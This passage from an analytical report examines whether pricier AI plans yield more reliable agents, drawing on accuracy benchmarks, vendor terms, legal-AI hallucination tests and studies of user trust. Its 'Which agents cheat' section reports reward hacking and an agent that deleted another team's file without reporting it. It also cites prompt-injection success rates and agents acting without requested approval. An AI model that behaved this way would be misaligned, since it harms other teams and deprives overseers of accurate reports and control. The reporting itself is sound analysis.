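The paid tool solves more of the user's problems, but its answers are less likely to be right than the free tool's. Which tool is better depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose that when a tool declines, the user spends $5 worth of time finding the answer, and that acting on a wrong answer costs $20. Over the 100 questions, the free tool's failures cost $725 and the paid tool's cost $925. The paid tool is better only if a wrong answer costs less than about $6.67, which is not much more than the $5 cost of a refusal.

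A user who quickly spots a wrong answer loses little more than the time it takes to look up the right one. The paid tool could therefore be the better choice only for people who check its answers. They would have good reason to buy the upgrade, but also to give it less autonomy than the cheaper tool.

The Tow Center study also found that the tools rarely warned users that an answer might be wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer. A user would have struggled to tell from its tone which answers to check.

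The test had several limits. The researchers ran each query only once, and the same tool might have answered differently a second time. Grok 2 and Grok 3 were also different models, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the model. The test covered one narrow task, identifying news excerpts, and it used search tools rather than agents carrying out long jobs. Companies have since replaced the models many times.

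The scoring was also strict, since an answer that identified the right article and publisher but gave a broken link counted as partially incorrect. Grok 3 answered 94% of its 200 queries incorrectly, so it gave at most 12 correct answers, and its lead over Grok 2 in correct answers must have been small. But 154 of its citations led to error pages, so invented links may account for much of that 94%.

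Newer models still differ in how readily they decline. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember answered 21.1% of questions correctly and declined 64%, while Haiku 5.5 answered 34.7% correctly. Ember gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 17.4% of the questions it didn't get right. This hallucination rate was half of Haiku's.

Those figures imply that Ember answered about 14% of all the questions wrongly and Haiku about 23%. Haiku gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Ember, much like the paid tools in the Tow Center test. When either model answered, it was right roughly 60% of the time. The two models have the same list prices for input and output, so a buyer could not have used those prices to tell which was more likely to decline to answer.

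### Longer answers from the paid model

A more recent study, *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026), compared paid and free models but did not test whether their answers were correct. In March 2026, Scherr sent health questions to three OpenAI models representing different tiers of ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available to free users until the previous month, GPT-5.2-chat was the standard model at the time, and GPT-5.2-thinking was the paid one.

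The questions covered 11 topics, such as sleep, acne and diabetes. Each had a plain version and a version that mentioned a social media influencer. Scherr repeated every combination 20 times, collecting 1,320 answers, and used software to measure their length, readability, tone and bias.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2-chat | GPT-5.2-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Free until February 2026 | Free | Paid |
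| Average length in words | 227 | 305 | 423 |
| Readability (higher is easier) | 26.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

The paid model wrote the longest answers, but they were only slightly easier to read than the newer free model's. Most of the improvement came from the older free model to the newer one. All three models' average readability scores were well below about 60, the score that matches official American advice on patient health materials.

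Scherr also reports that the paid model's answers were colder and more biased, but the evidence for bias is weak. A small language model rated each answer from 0 to 1 on six types of bias, and the averages for all six were between 0.65 and 0.72. Religious bias averaged 0.65 even though the questions were about subjects like back pain and skin care, so the ratings probably reflect something other than bias.

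Two other results support this. The six scores rose and fell almost together, which suggests that the software was detecting one general feature of the text rather than six separate biases. Differences between the models and between the two kinds of question together explained only 3% to 4% of the variation. Scherr cautions that the scores do not confirm actual bias and recommends checking a sample by hand.

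Scherr's finding about length may matter more for trust. If readers take a long answer as a sign of care, the paid model could seem more reliable without being more accurate. Scherr's study had no human readers, so it cannot show whether people read length this way.

### Which agents cheat

An agent can also fail by appearing to finish a task when it has broken the rules or missed the task's purpose. In one form of this, called reward hacking, the agent finds a shortcut that satisfies whatever measures its success. Reliability, as defined earlier, includes staying within instructions, so an agent that cheats is unreliable even if its output looks right.

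Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which it cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't file a report, so the person who assigned the task would have seen only that there was more space.

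| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The clearest price comparison is between Fable and Opus 5.5. Fable costs twice as much per token and succeeded on about twice as many freelance projects, but the two models cheated equally often. Their cheating rates could still differ modestly, because the estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

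Across the market, stronger models seem to cheat less. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test, and they also held the top five places in Artificial Analysis's index when its current version launched in October. The four publicly downloadable models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Since the strongest models tend to be expensive, a buyer who expects better behaviour from a more expensive agent may often be right.

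There are large exceptions, however. In the comparison of models with similar index scores, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 50.5% of the factual questions correctly, well ahead of Haiku and Ember, but it also cheated the most in Gray Swan's test. A user who inferred from its knowledge that it would behave well as an agent would have been wrong.

A model's release date can matter as much as its product tier. Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. A subscriber who kept using the older model, which has almost the same name, would have had an agent that cheated more than three times as often.

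The ranking changes again for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's estimates of the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The estimate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might therefore choose a different model from a company whose agent works only on internal files.

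None of these figures measures how often an agent fails overall. An agent that never cheats can still fail at its task, and one that cheats in 4% of test runs may cheat more or less often at work. Cheating is also hard to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI model to read the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it has a commercial interest because it also sells private tests to AI developers.

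Cheating is particularly harmful to users who judge an agent only by its finished work. In the storage example, the free space alone would have made the task look successful, and the user might have asked to approve fewer steps the next time. To catch the mistake, the user would have had to check which files the agent deleted.

### The model behind a plan can change

All of these tests measure models rather than the plans customers buy. The plan pages don't list success rates, so customers have to work out which model they are using and look for tests of it. That model can change while the price stays the same. Scherr notes that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT's free tier in February 2026. Anyone who had learned when to trust GPT-4o had to start again with its replacement.

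The model can also change within a day, as it did for free ChatGPT users who reached their message limit. Users who pay for the strongest model don't always get it either. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis still lists its result for Fable 5.2 under the label "Default Fallback".

Occasional switches of this kind can change whether a user should check an agent's work. Suppose a paid model succeeds on 92% of tasks, just above the 90% at which checking stops being worthwhile in the earlier example. If the vendor sends one request in ten to a model that succeeds 70% of the time, the overall rate falls to 89.8%, and checking becomes worthwhile again. If the product showed which requests had gone to the weaker model, the user could check only those.

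Subscribers may also run a model at a lower effort setting than the testers did, for example to meet a deadline or stay within a usage limit. The scores for Fable, Haiku and both Muse models come from their maximum setting, at which Fable took an average of 44 minutes per task. The loss from a lower setting can be small. Artificial Analysis found that Muse Ember scored 36 at its maximum setting and 34 at the next one down. The loss could be larger for other models and tasks, even though the price of the plan would be the same.

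## What do vendors tell buyers about reliability?

Plan pages don't list success rates, so buyers have to judge an agent from its advertising, help pages and contract. Vendors write these for different purposes, and each can give a customer a quite different idea of how closely to supervise the agent.

### Three accounts of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as research, spreadsheets and reports. On its sales page, *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic suggests having it build a marketing report every Monday, review incoming contracts and reconcile accounts. The table compares that page with Anthropic's safety guide, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, and its two standard contracts, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and the *Commercial Terms of Service*.

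| | Sales page | Safety guide | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Customers come back to "polished work". | Claude "can sometimes make mistakes". | Anthropic does not guarantee accuracy. |
| Supervision | A scheduled task "runs unattended", and the customer reviews the result. | Check the results after each run. Don't schedule purchases, messages or anything hard to undo. | Consumers should not rely on outputs or actions without checking them. Businesses must judge where human review is appropriate. |
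| Liability | Not mentioned. | The user is responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. | Anthropic limits what it will pay. |

The clearest conflict is over financial files. On the sales page, Anthropic suggests pointing Claude at a folder of "regional exports and budget files" to help close a company's books. In the safety guide, it advises against giving access to sensitive local files, "like financial documents". The two pieces of advice are compatible only if the company's budget files aren't sensitive. The warning is mainly about prompt injection, not Claude's accounting ability. But a buyer who read only the sales page would probably give Claude more access than the safety guide recommends.

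The sales page and the safety guide are closer on unattended work. Most of the sales examples end in a slide deck, memo or spreadsheet that someone can check before using it, and the safety guide recommends starting with similar low-risk tasks. But the sales page leaves out the guide's advice on what not to schedule. It also has the heading "Claude asks before acting", although the text beneath tells customers to turn on a permission setting for this. According to the safety guide, nothing checks the agent's actions if a user chooses "Skip all approvals", except that Claude still asks before permanently deleting files.

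Anthropic also links price to the kind of work a customer might hand over. It recommends the $20 Pro plan for "quick tasks like organizing a folder", the $100 Max plan for "longer, more complex tasks" and the $200 Ultra plan for people who "hand off work throughout the day". These descriptions make sense as advice about usage limits, because long tasks quickly use up a monthly plan's allowance, and Max and Ultra also include some use of a stronger model. But a customer could easily conclude that an agent on a more expensive plan needs less supervision.

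### What the contracts promise

Anthropic applies the same consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans. Users on all three agree that Claude's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". Someone who pays $100 a month therefore gets no stronger guarantee of accuracy than someone who pays nothing.

Business customers don't get a warranty either. Under the commercial terms, Anthropic provides its services "as is", and the customer must warn its own users to check factual claims independently. An office worker whose employer bought the agent should receive this warning, but that may depend on the employer passing it on.

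The most a customer could recover does change with price. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the greater of six months of fees or $100. That comes to $100 for a free user, $120 for a Pro subscriber who pays monthly and $600 for a Max subscriber. The commercial limit is 12 months of fees, so a company with 50 Team seats at $20 a month could recover at most $12,000 if an agent's mistake cost it $100,000. The terms also exclude some kinds of loss, including lost profits and lost data.

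OpenAI's *Business terms* assign responsibility in much the same way, making customers "solely responsible" for how they use outputs and for checking their accuracy.

Microsoft used the bluntest wording. In the consumer terms for Copilot that took effect in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) told users the product was "for entertainment purposes only" and not to rely on it for important advice. The same revision added terms for "Actions", the tasks Copilot carries out for a user, and made the user solely responsible for the results. According to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*, Microsoft later called the entertainment phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion and said it would change the wording.

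Those terms did not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work, unless an app said otherwise. Microsoft (2026) also publishes separate documentation for individuals and for organisations. Someone who uses Copilot at home and at the office may see one product name and not realise that different terms and guidance apply.

### The case for the vendors

Vendors can fairly say that they warn people. Anthropic publishes a detailed safety guide, and even on its sales page it repeatedly describes Claude's work as something the customer will review. On a second product page, also titled *Claude Cowork*, it says that "consequential decisions remain with the user".

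Limits on liability are also normal for software. ConductAtlas, a service that tags contract clauses, counts similar limits on 285 of the 352 platforms it tracks (*Limitation of Liability Cap*), though the count is rough. A vendor charging $20 a month can't know whether a customer will use the agent to sort holiday photos or prepare a tax return, and it could not insure every possible use at that price.

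Almost every vendor disclaims accuracy, so buyers can learn little from a disclaimer about how reliable a particular agent is. A company would probably use the same wording whether its agent succeeded 99% or 60% of the time. Advice to check everything protects users who follow it, but it doesn't help them decide which checks are worth the effort, and checking everything would use up much of the time that an unattended agent saves.

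### What enterprise assurances cover

Enterprise buyers also receive assurances about security, data and legal claims. These are worth having, but they don't address the risk that an agent will make a mistake, such as putting the wrong revenue figure in a report to the board.

A security audit does not measure how often an AI agent gets an answer right, such as a customer's revenue figure. Anthropic, for example, offers customers its SOC 2 Type II reports, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Every SOC 2 audit covers security, and a company can add categories such as availability and confidentiality. The optional processing integrity category covers whether systems handle data completely and accurately, but even there the auditor tests the company's controls, not the accuracy of its agent's answers.

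Data protection terms would not have helped either. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on a business customer's content and require it to keep that content confidential, but these protections apply whether or not a figure is correct.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover certain legal claims against the customer, would not help either. Anthropic's indemnity covers claims that a customer's paid use of the service, or its output, violated someone else's intellectual property rights. It would apply if the report copied a protected text, but not if investors sued over the revenue figure. Exceptions include cases where the customer modified the output or should have known that the use infringed someone's rights.

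The copyright indemnity is still a benefit of paying. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* notes that AI vendors generally don't extend such protection to users of free versions. Anthropic's liability limit doesn't apply to the indemnity, so the company accepts much more risk over copyright than over wrong answers.

Buyers may treat these assurances as evidence that an agent does its work well. This hypothesis is plausible because a logo can change how people see a chatbot without changing how it performs. The inference would even be somewhat reasonable, since a company that is careful about security may be careful about other things. But the people who request audit reports are often security specialists who know what the reports cover. The employees who later use the agent may only hear that the company approved it. Researchers could test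 the hypothesis by giving two groups of buyers the same record of an agent's successes and failures, showing only one group a security certificate, and comparing how much work each group would let the agent do without review.

### Testing a "hallucination-free" product

Researchers have tested in detail the accuracy claims that legal research companies made for their AI products. In 2023 and 2024, these companies advertised that the products would avoid hallucinations, meaning false or invented information. Lawyers had reason to care, because a New York court had already punished one for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said the company's method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

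In that method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a legal database for documents relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model to use in writing its answer. The model no longer has to depend on what it learned in training, but the search can return the wrong documents, and the model can misinterpret even relevant ones.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the claims with 202 questions. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or time, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They ran the tests in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another grader independently scored a sample of 48 answers and agreed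 with the original grades 85% of the time.

The table gives the results from the 2024 preprint by Magesh and colleagues. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave no source for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
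| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI largely because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, roughly 21% of Lexis+ AI's contained a hallucination, compared with about 45% for each of the Thomson Reuters tools. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which created more chances for error and made them slower to check.

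A claim about citations can be true and still mislead, as one exchange with Lexis+ AI shows. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist, the tool described a real case and linked to it. A lawyer who clicked the link would have found a genuine court decision and might have stopped checking there.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison. The comparison somewhat favoured the legal tools, because GPT-4 had no database to search and the researchers had told it not to hedge unless necessary. The two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more trustworthy. Lawyers who expected a specialist product to make fewer things up were therefore only partly right, and the "hallucination-free" claim did not justify using the tools'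 answers without checking them.

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main research tool. A Thomson Reuters spokesperson complained in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* that the researchers had used the wrong product for the task. The researchers replied that the company had denied their requests for access to the right one, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

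Thomson Reuters responded to the Stanford study by saying its own tests showed about 90% accuracy. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company had used hundreds of real legal questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. It also said it advised customers not to treat the tool as a replacement for thorough research. LexisNexis replied in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its promise was "not perfection", only that the linked citations were free of hallucinations.

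Both accuracy figures for Westlaw could be right. The researchers included many questions about overturned cases and differences between courts, while Thomson Reuters based its figure on customers' use of the tool, and customers' questions may have been easier. But even the company's figure would not justify skipping checks in most legal work. At 90% accuracy, skipping a check makes sense only if the check costs more than a tenth of what a mistake would cost, and a mistake in a court filing can lead to a fine for the lawyer and the loss of the client's case.

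Thomson Reuters also said that customers who tried the tool before its release were extremely positive "even when they found inaccuracies themselves". They may have valued the time it saved. Since customers can praise a tool they know makes mistakes, a vendor's testimonials are poor evidence of accuracy.

No later test establishes how much these products have improved. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three other legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and human lawyers on 200 research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of one another and did better than the lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Business Wire's *Vals Legal AI Report Establishes Alexi as a Leading Legal AI Platform* (2025), a press release, lists accuracy of 80% for Alexi and 71% for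 the lawyers.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent from the benchmark. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry look better than it is. The small gap between the specialist tools and ChatGPT suggests that a product made for lawyers is not necessarily much more accurate than a general one.

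### What drivers made of "Autopilot"

Driver assistance systems provide better evidence of how a product's name affects what people think they can safely do. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five systems, all of which required the driver's constant attention. The survey gave the systems' names but not their makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", Tesla's system, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names.

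The survey asked respondents what they believed and did not observe how they drove. Many had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so their answers may reflect its reputation as well as its name. But their mistake is similar to the kind that matters with AI agents, because they were judging how much supervision a system needed, not just whether it was good.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles objected to Tesla's wording on similar grounds. From 2021, Tesla advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" by describing trips that needed "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", though the cars could not drive themselves. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was misleading and broke state law. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) quotes the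 judge as saying the name belonged to an "unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV instead gave the company 60 days to change its marketing, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept both licences, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports. It had already renamed its other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

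Names such as "Pro" and "Enterprise" don't describe how much supervision an agent needs, so they probably mislead people less than "Autopilot" did. A phrase like "runs unattended" is more like "Autopilot". It is true of Cowork's scheduled tasks, but a customer may think it means that nobody needs to check the work.

### Penalties for false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has acted against several companies over their claims about AI. One of them, Workado, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025), independent testing found that the tool was 53% accurate on general text, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss.

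The FTC alleged that Workado had trained its tool almost entirely on academic writing but sold it for much wider use. Mondaq's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* describes the final order, which requires the company to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim, notify affected customers and report to the FTC each year for four years.

The FTC accused Air AI, which sold an AI tool to entrepreneurs and small businesses, of making deceptive claims about business growth, earnings and refunds. CFO Dive reports that the company agreed to a much larger judgment of $18 million, but its operators will pay only $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. According to Everything-PR (2026), the largest judgments in these AI cases have concerned promises about earnings, not product accuracy.

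The FTC has also narrowed its approach. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has cut back on cases about AI products' capabilities but still pursues companies that make false statements about the products. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, but in 2026 it resolved its cases against Air AI and another company, Growth Cave. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the FTC's promise to act against companies that deceive consumers about "what their AI products or services can do".

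The FTC could test Workado's claim of 98% accuracy in a way that nobody could test a promise of "polished work". A vendor that published success rates for its agents would help customers decide how much autonomy to give the agents, but would also take on a legal risk that competitors with vaguer advertising avoid.

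## What makes individual users give an agent more freedom to act?

People tend to give an agent more autonomy once they have used it for a while and trust it, and less when it is about to do something they can't undo. No vendor appears to have published its customers' permission settings by plan, so it is unknown whether a more expensive plan also leads people to give an agent more autonomy.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

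The most detailed data come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady build-up of trust. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to switch to the setting they preferred. People who disliked the agent also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such frequent users may have been more willing to give the agent control from the start.

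Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (single stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though not every interruption reflects careful checking. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

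Anthropic argues that users generally give Claude less autonomy than it can handle. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted about 42 minutes, while the research group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That success rate is a poor reason to stop checking the model's work, and Anthropic also cautions that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

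Data on Anthropic's staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If those success rates are right (Claude itself did the grading), the agent's improvement justified the extra autonomy the staff gave it.

### Approving a step is not the same as checking it

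Users who approve every step may not be reading what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for whole tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in "bypass permissions" mode, which has no prompts.

Most permission prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

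Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was promoting auto mode, whose AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

If real users are like the testers, turning off the prompts removes less protection than it seems to. In the first section's example, a check cost $5 and a missed failure cost $50. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of failures saves an average of $6.80 per failure, so the check is worth $5 only if the agent fails almost three-quarters of the time. Glancing at a prompt costs far less than $5, but it may also achieve very little. Researchers who want to know whether expensive plans make people careless therefore need to count the errors people miss as well as record their permission settings.

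Permission settings can be misleading, and vendors decide some of the autonomy that users appear to grant. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected "Needs approval". In ChatGPT's agent mode, users could not set permissions for the remote browser.

### OpenAI's data on delegation

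OpenAI's published figures measure how much work people hand to Codex, but not what they allow it to do without approval. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), the study behind the figures, divides users into OpenAI employees, people at other organisations and individuals. The numbers in the table come from Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) and Antoine Buteau's summary of the study, *Agentic AI turns work into delegation*.

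| | OpenAI employees | Other organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of the text that ChatGPT and Codex produced | 99.8% | 63% | 16.5% |
| Codex users who ran only one task at a time | 10.7% | about 67% | about 64% |

Organisations used Codex for a much larger share of their work than individuals did, but their staff were no more likely to run several agents at once, which is harder to supervise.

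These figures can't show whether paying matters, because *The Shift to Agentic AI* counts everyone on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans as an individual user. OpenAI's employees, who presumably pay nothing for Codex, delegated the most. They have no usage limits and share advice about using it, and some of them built it. Easy access and know-how may therefore greatly increase delegation, regardless of price.

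### Trust and the task

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, between April and July 2026. Respondents rated how much of each of nine everyday tasks, from booking travel to coping with emotional distress, they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

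Trust was the factor most closely linked to how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more, and each extra point of expected financial savings was associated with wanting 0.07 points more. Income made no statistically significant difference.

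The type of task mattered too. Respondents wanted the most automation for travel (2.40) and the least for mental health and emotional support (1.51), where they also trusted AI least. Many wanted an agent to do most of the work but leave the final decision to them. For example, one wanted it to find appointment times and then ask before confirming.

Wheeler and colleagues asked people whether they expected using an agent to increase their expenses, but did not vary the agent's price. The answers were not clearly linked to how much automation people wanted. This is weak evidence against a large effect of cost, since expecting to spend more is different from having paid for a premium plan.

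The survey also suggests that trust can come before payment. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 50% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee. Among people willing to pay, however, trust did not predict how much they would pay. If real customers behave the same way, selection alone would create a gap in trust between free and paying users, but it would be less likely to explain a gap between $20 and $200 subscribers.

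All of these answers are about imaginary agents. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use a real agent, the open-source OpenClaw, for five tasks. For each task, the students answered several questions on a scale of 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
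|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without a preview or a request for confirmation, even though its task was to write and send the message. One student acknowledged telling it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted at all, even when it did the job competently.

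The study suggests that people want control over actions that are irreversible and visible to others, and that high stakes alone don't make them want it. The assignment check had higher stakes, but the students could verify the agent's answer before submitting. However, the email task differed from the others in several ways, and the students also rated the agent's success lower on it. With only 20 participants and one task of this kind, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

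The students used the same agent throughout, but how much they wanted to approve its actions varied by more than two points across tasks. A product's tier also stays the same across tasks, so a premium label might persuade someone to let an agent search files freely without affecting whether they let it send email. A single average across tasks could hide this difference.

People may start out cautious and give an agent more freedom later. When participants in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) discussed agents that would manage household energy, all of them initially preferred one that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, although some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust. They were also wary of agents from companies with their own interests, such as energy suppliers. A high price might not reassure people who suspect the seller's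 motives.

### Who checks, and how quickly beliefs change

Trust matters most when the AI is wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted a website other than an AI tool for every question, and 63 never consulted one.

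Yazan and colleagues detected no difference in how often people checked these websites when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. But participants who trusted the chatbot more checked less and agreed with more of its wrong answers. An increase of one standard deviation in trust, roughly the gap between an average participant and one in the top sixth, was associated with double the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so participants who had caught the chatbot making mistakes may have lowered their ratings.

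The experiment also showed that a superficial cue can change reliance. Yazan and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot with a warmer style, including emojis and compliments. Its prepared answers had the same content, but these participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. A label such as "Pro" might have a similar effect.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured people's trust in an AI at the right time, before its next piece of advice. The participants included doctors, who diagnosed patients from written symptoms with the help of a simulated AI. When doctors initially disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high, compared with 8% if it was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% otherwise.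 The study had only about 20 doctors per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Another survey found no such link. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) asked 153 frequent chatbot users whether they generally trusted a chatbot's answers and whether they double-checked them before acting. The correlation between the two answers was 0.01, and the margin of error rules out anything more than a weak relationship in either direction. Two-thirds of the users also said they preferred to approve an AI's automatic actions before the AI took them.

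Pyae measured each attitude or habit with one question, and people may overestimate how often they check. The experiments deserve more weight because they recorded what people did. Still, some people probably check habitually however much they trust a chatbot, and paying for a better plan might not change that.

If a high price did raise someone's expectations, experience would correct them only slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 people worked with an AI that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel questions and 90% of picture questions. For each of ten questions of each type, they chose whether to answer it themselves or delegate it to the AI, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's accuracy again. They delegated more often when they thought the AI was more accurate.

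Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under probability theory. Suppose a subscriber expects a paid agent to succeed 95% of the time and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already watched it do ten tasks. The agent then succeeds on eight of the next ten. Adding the 9.5 expected successes to the 8 observed gives 17.5 out of 20, so the subscriber should lower the estimate to 87.5%. That is below the 90% threshold from the earlier example, so they should start checking the agent's work. A subscriber who moves only half as far ends up at about 91% and would not start checking.

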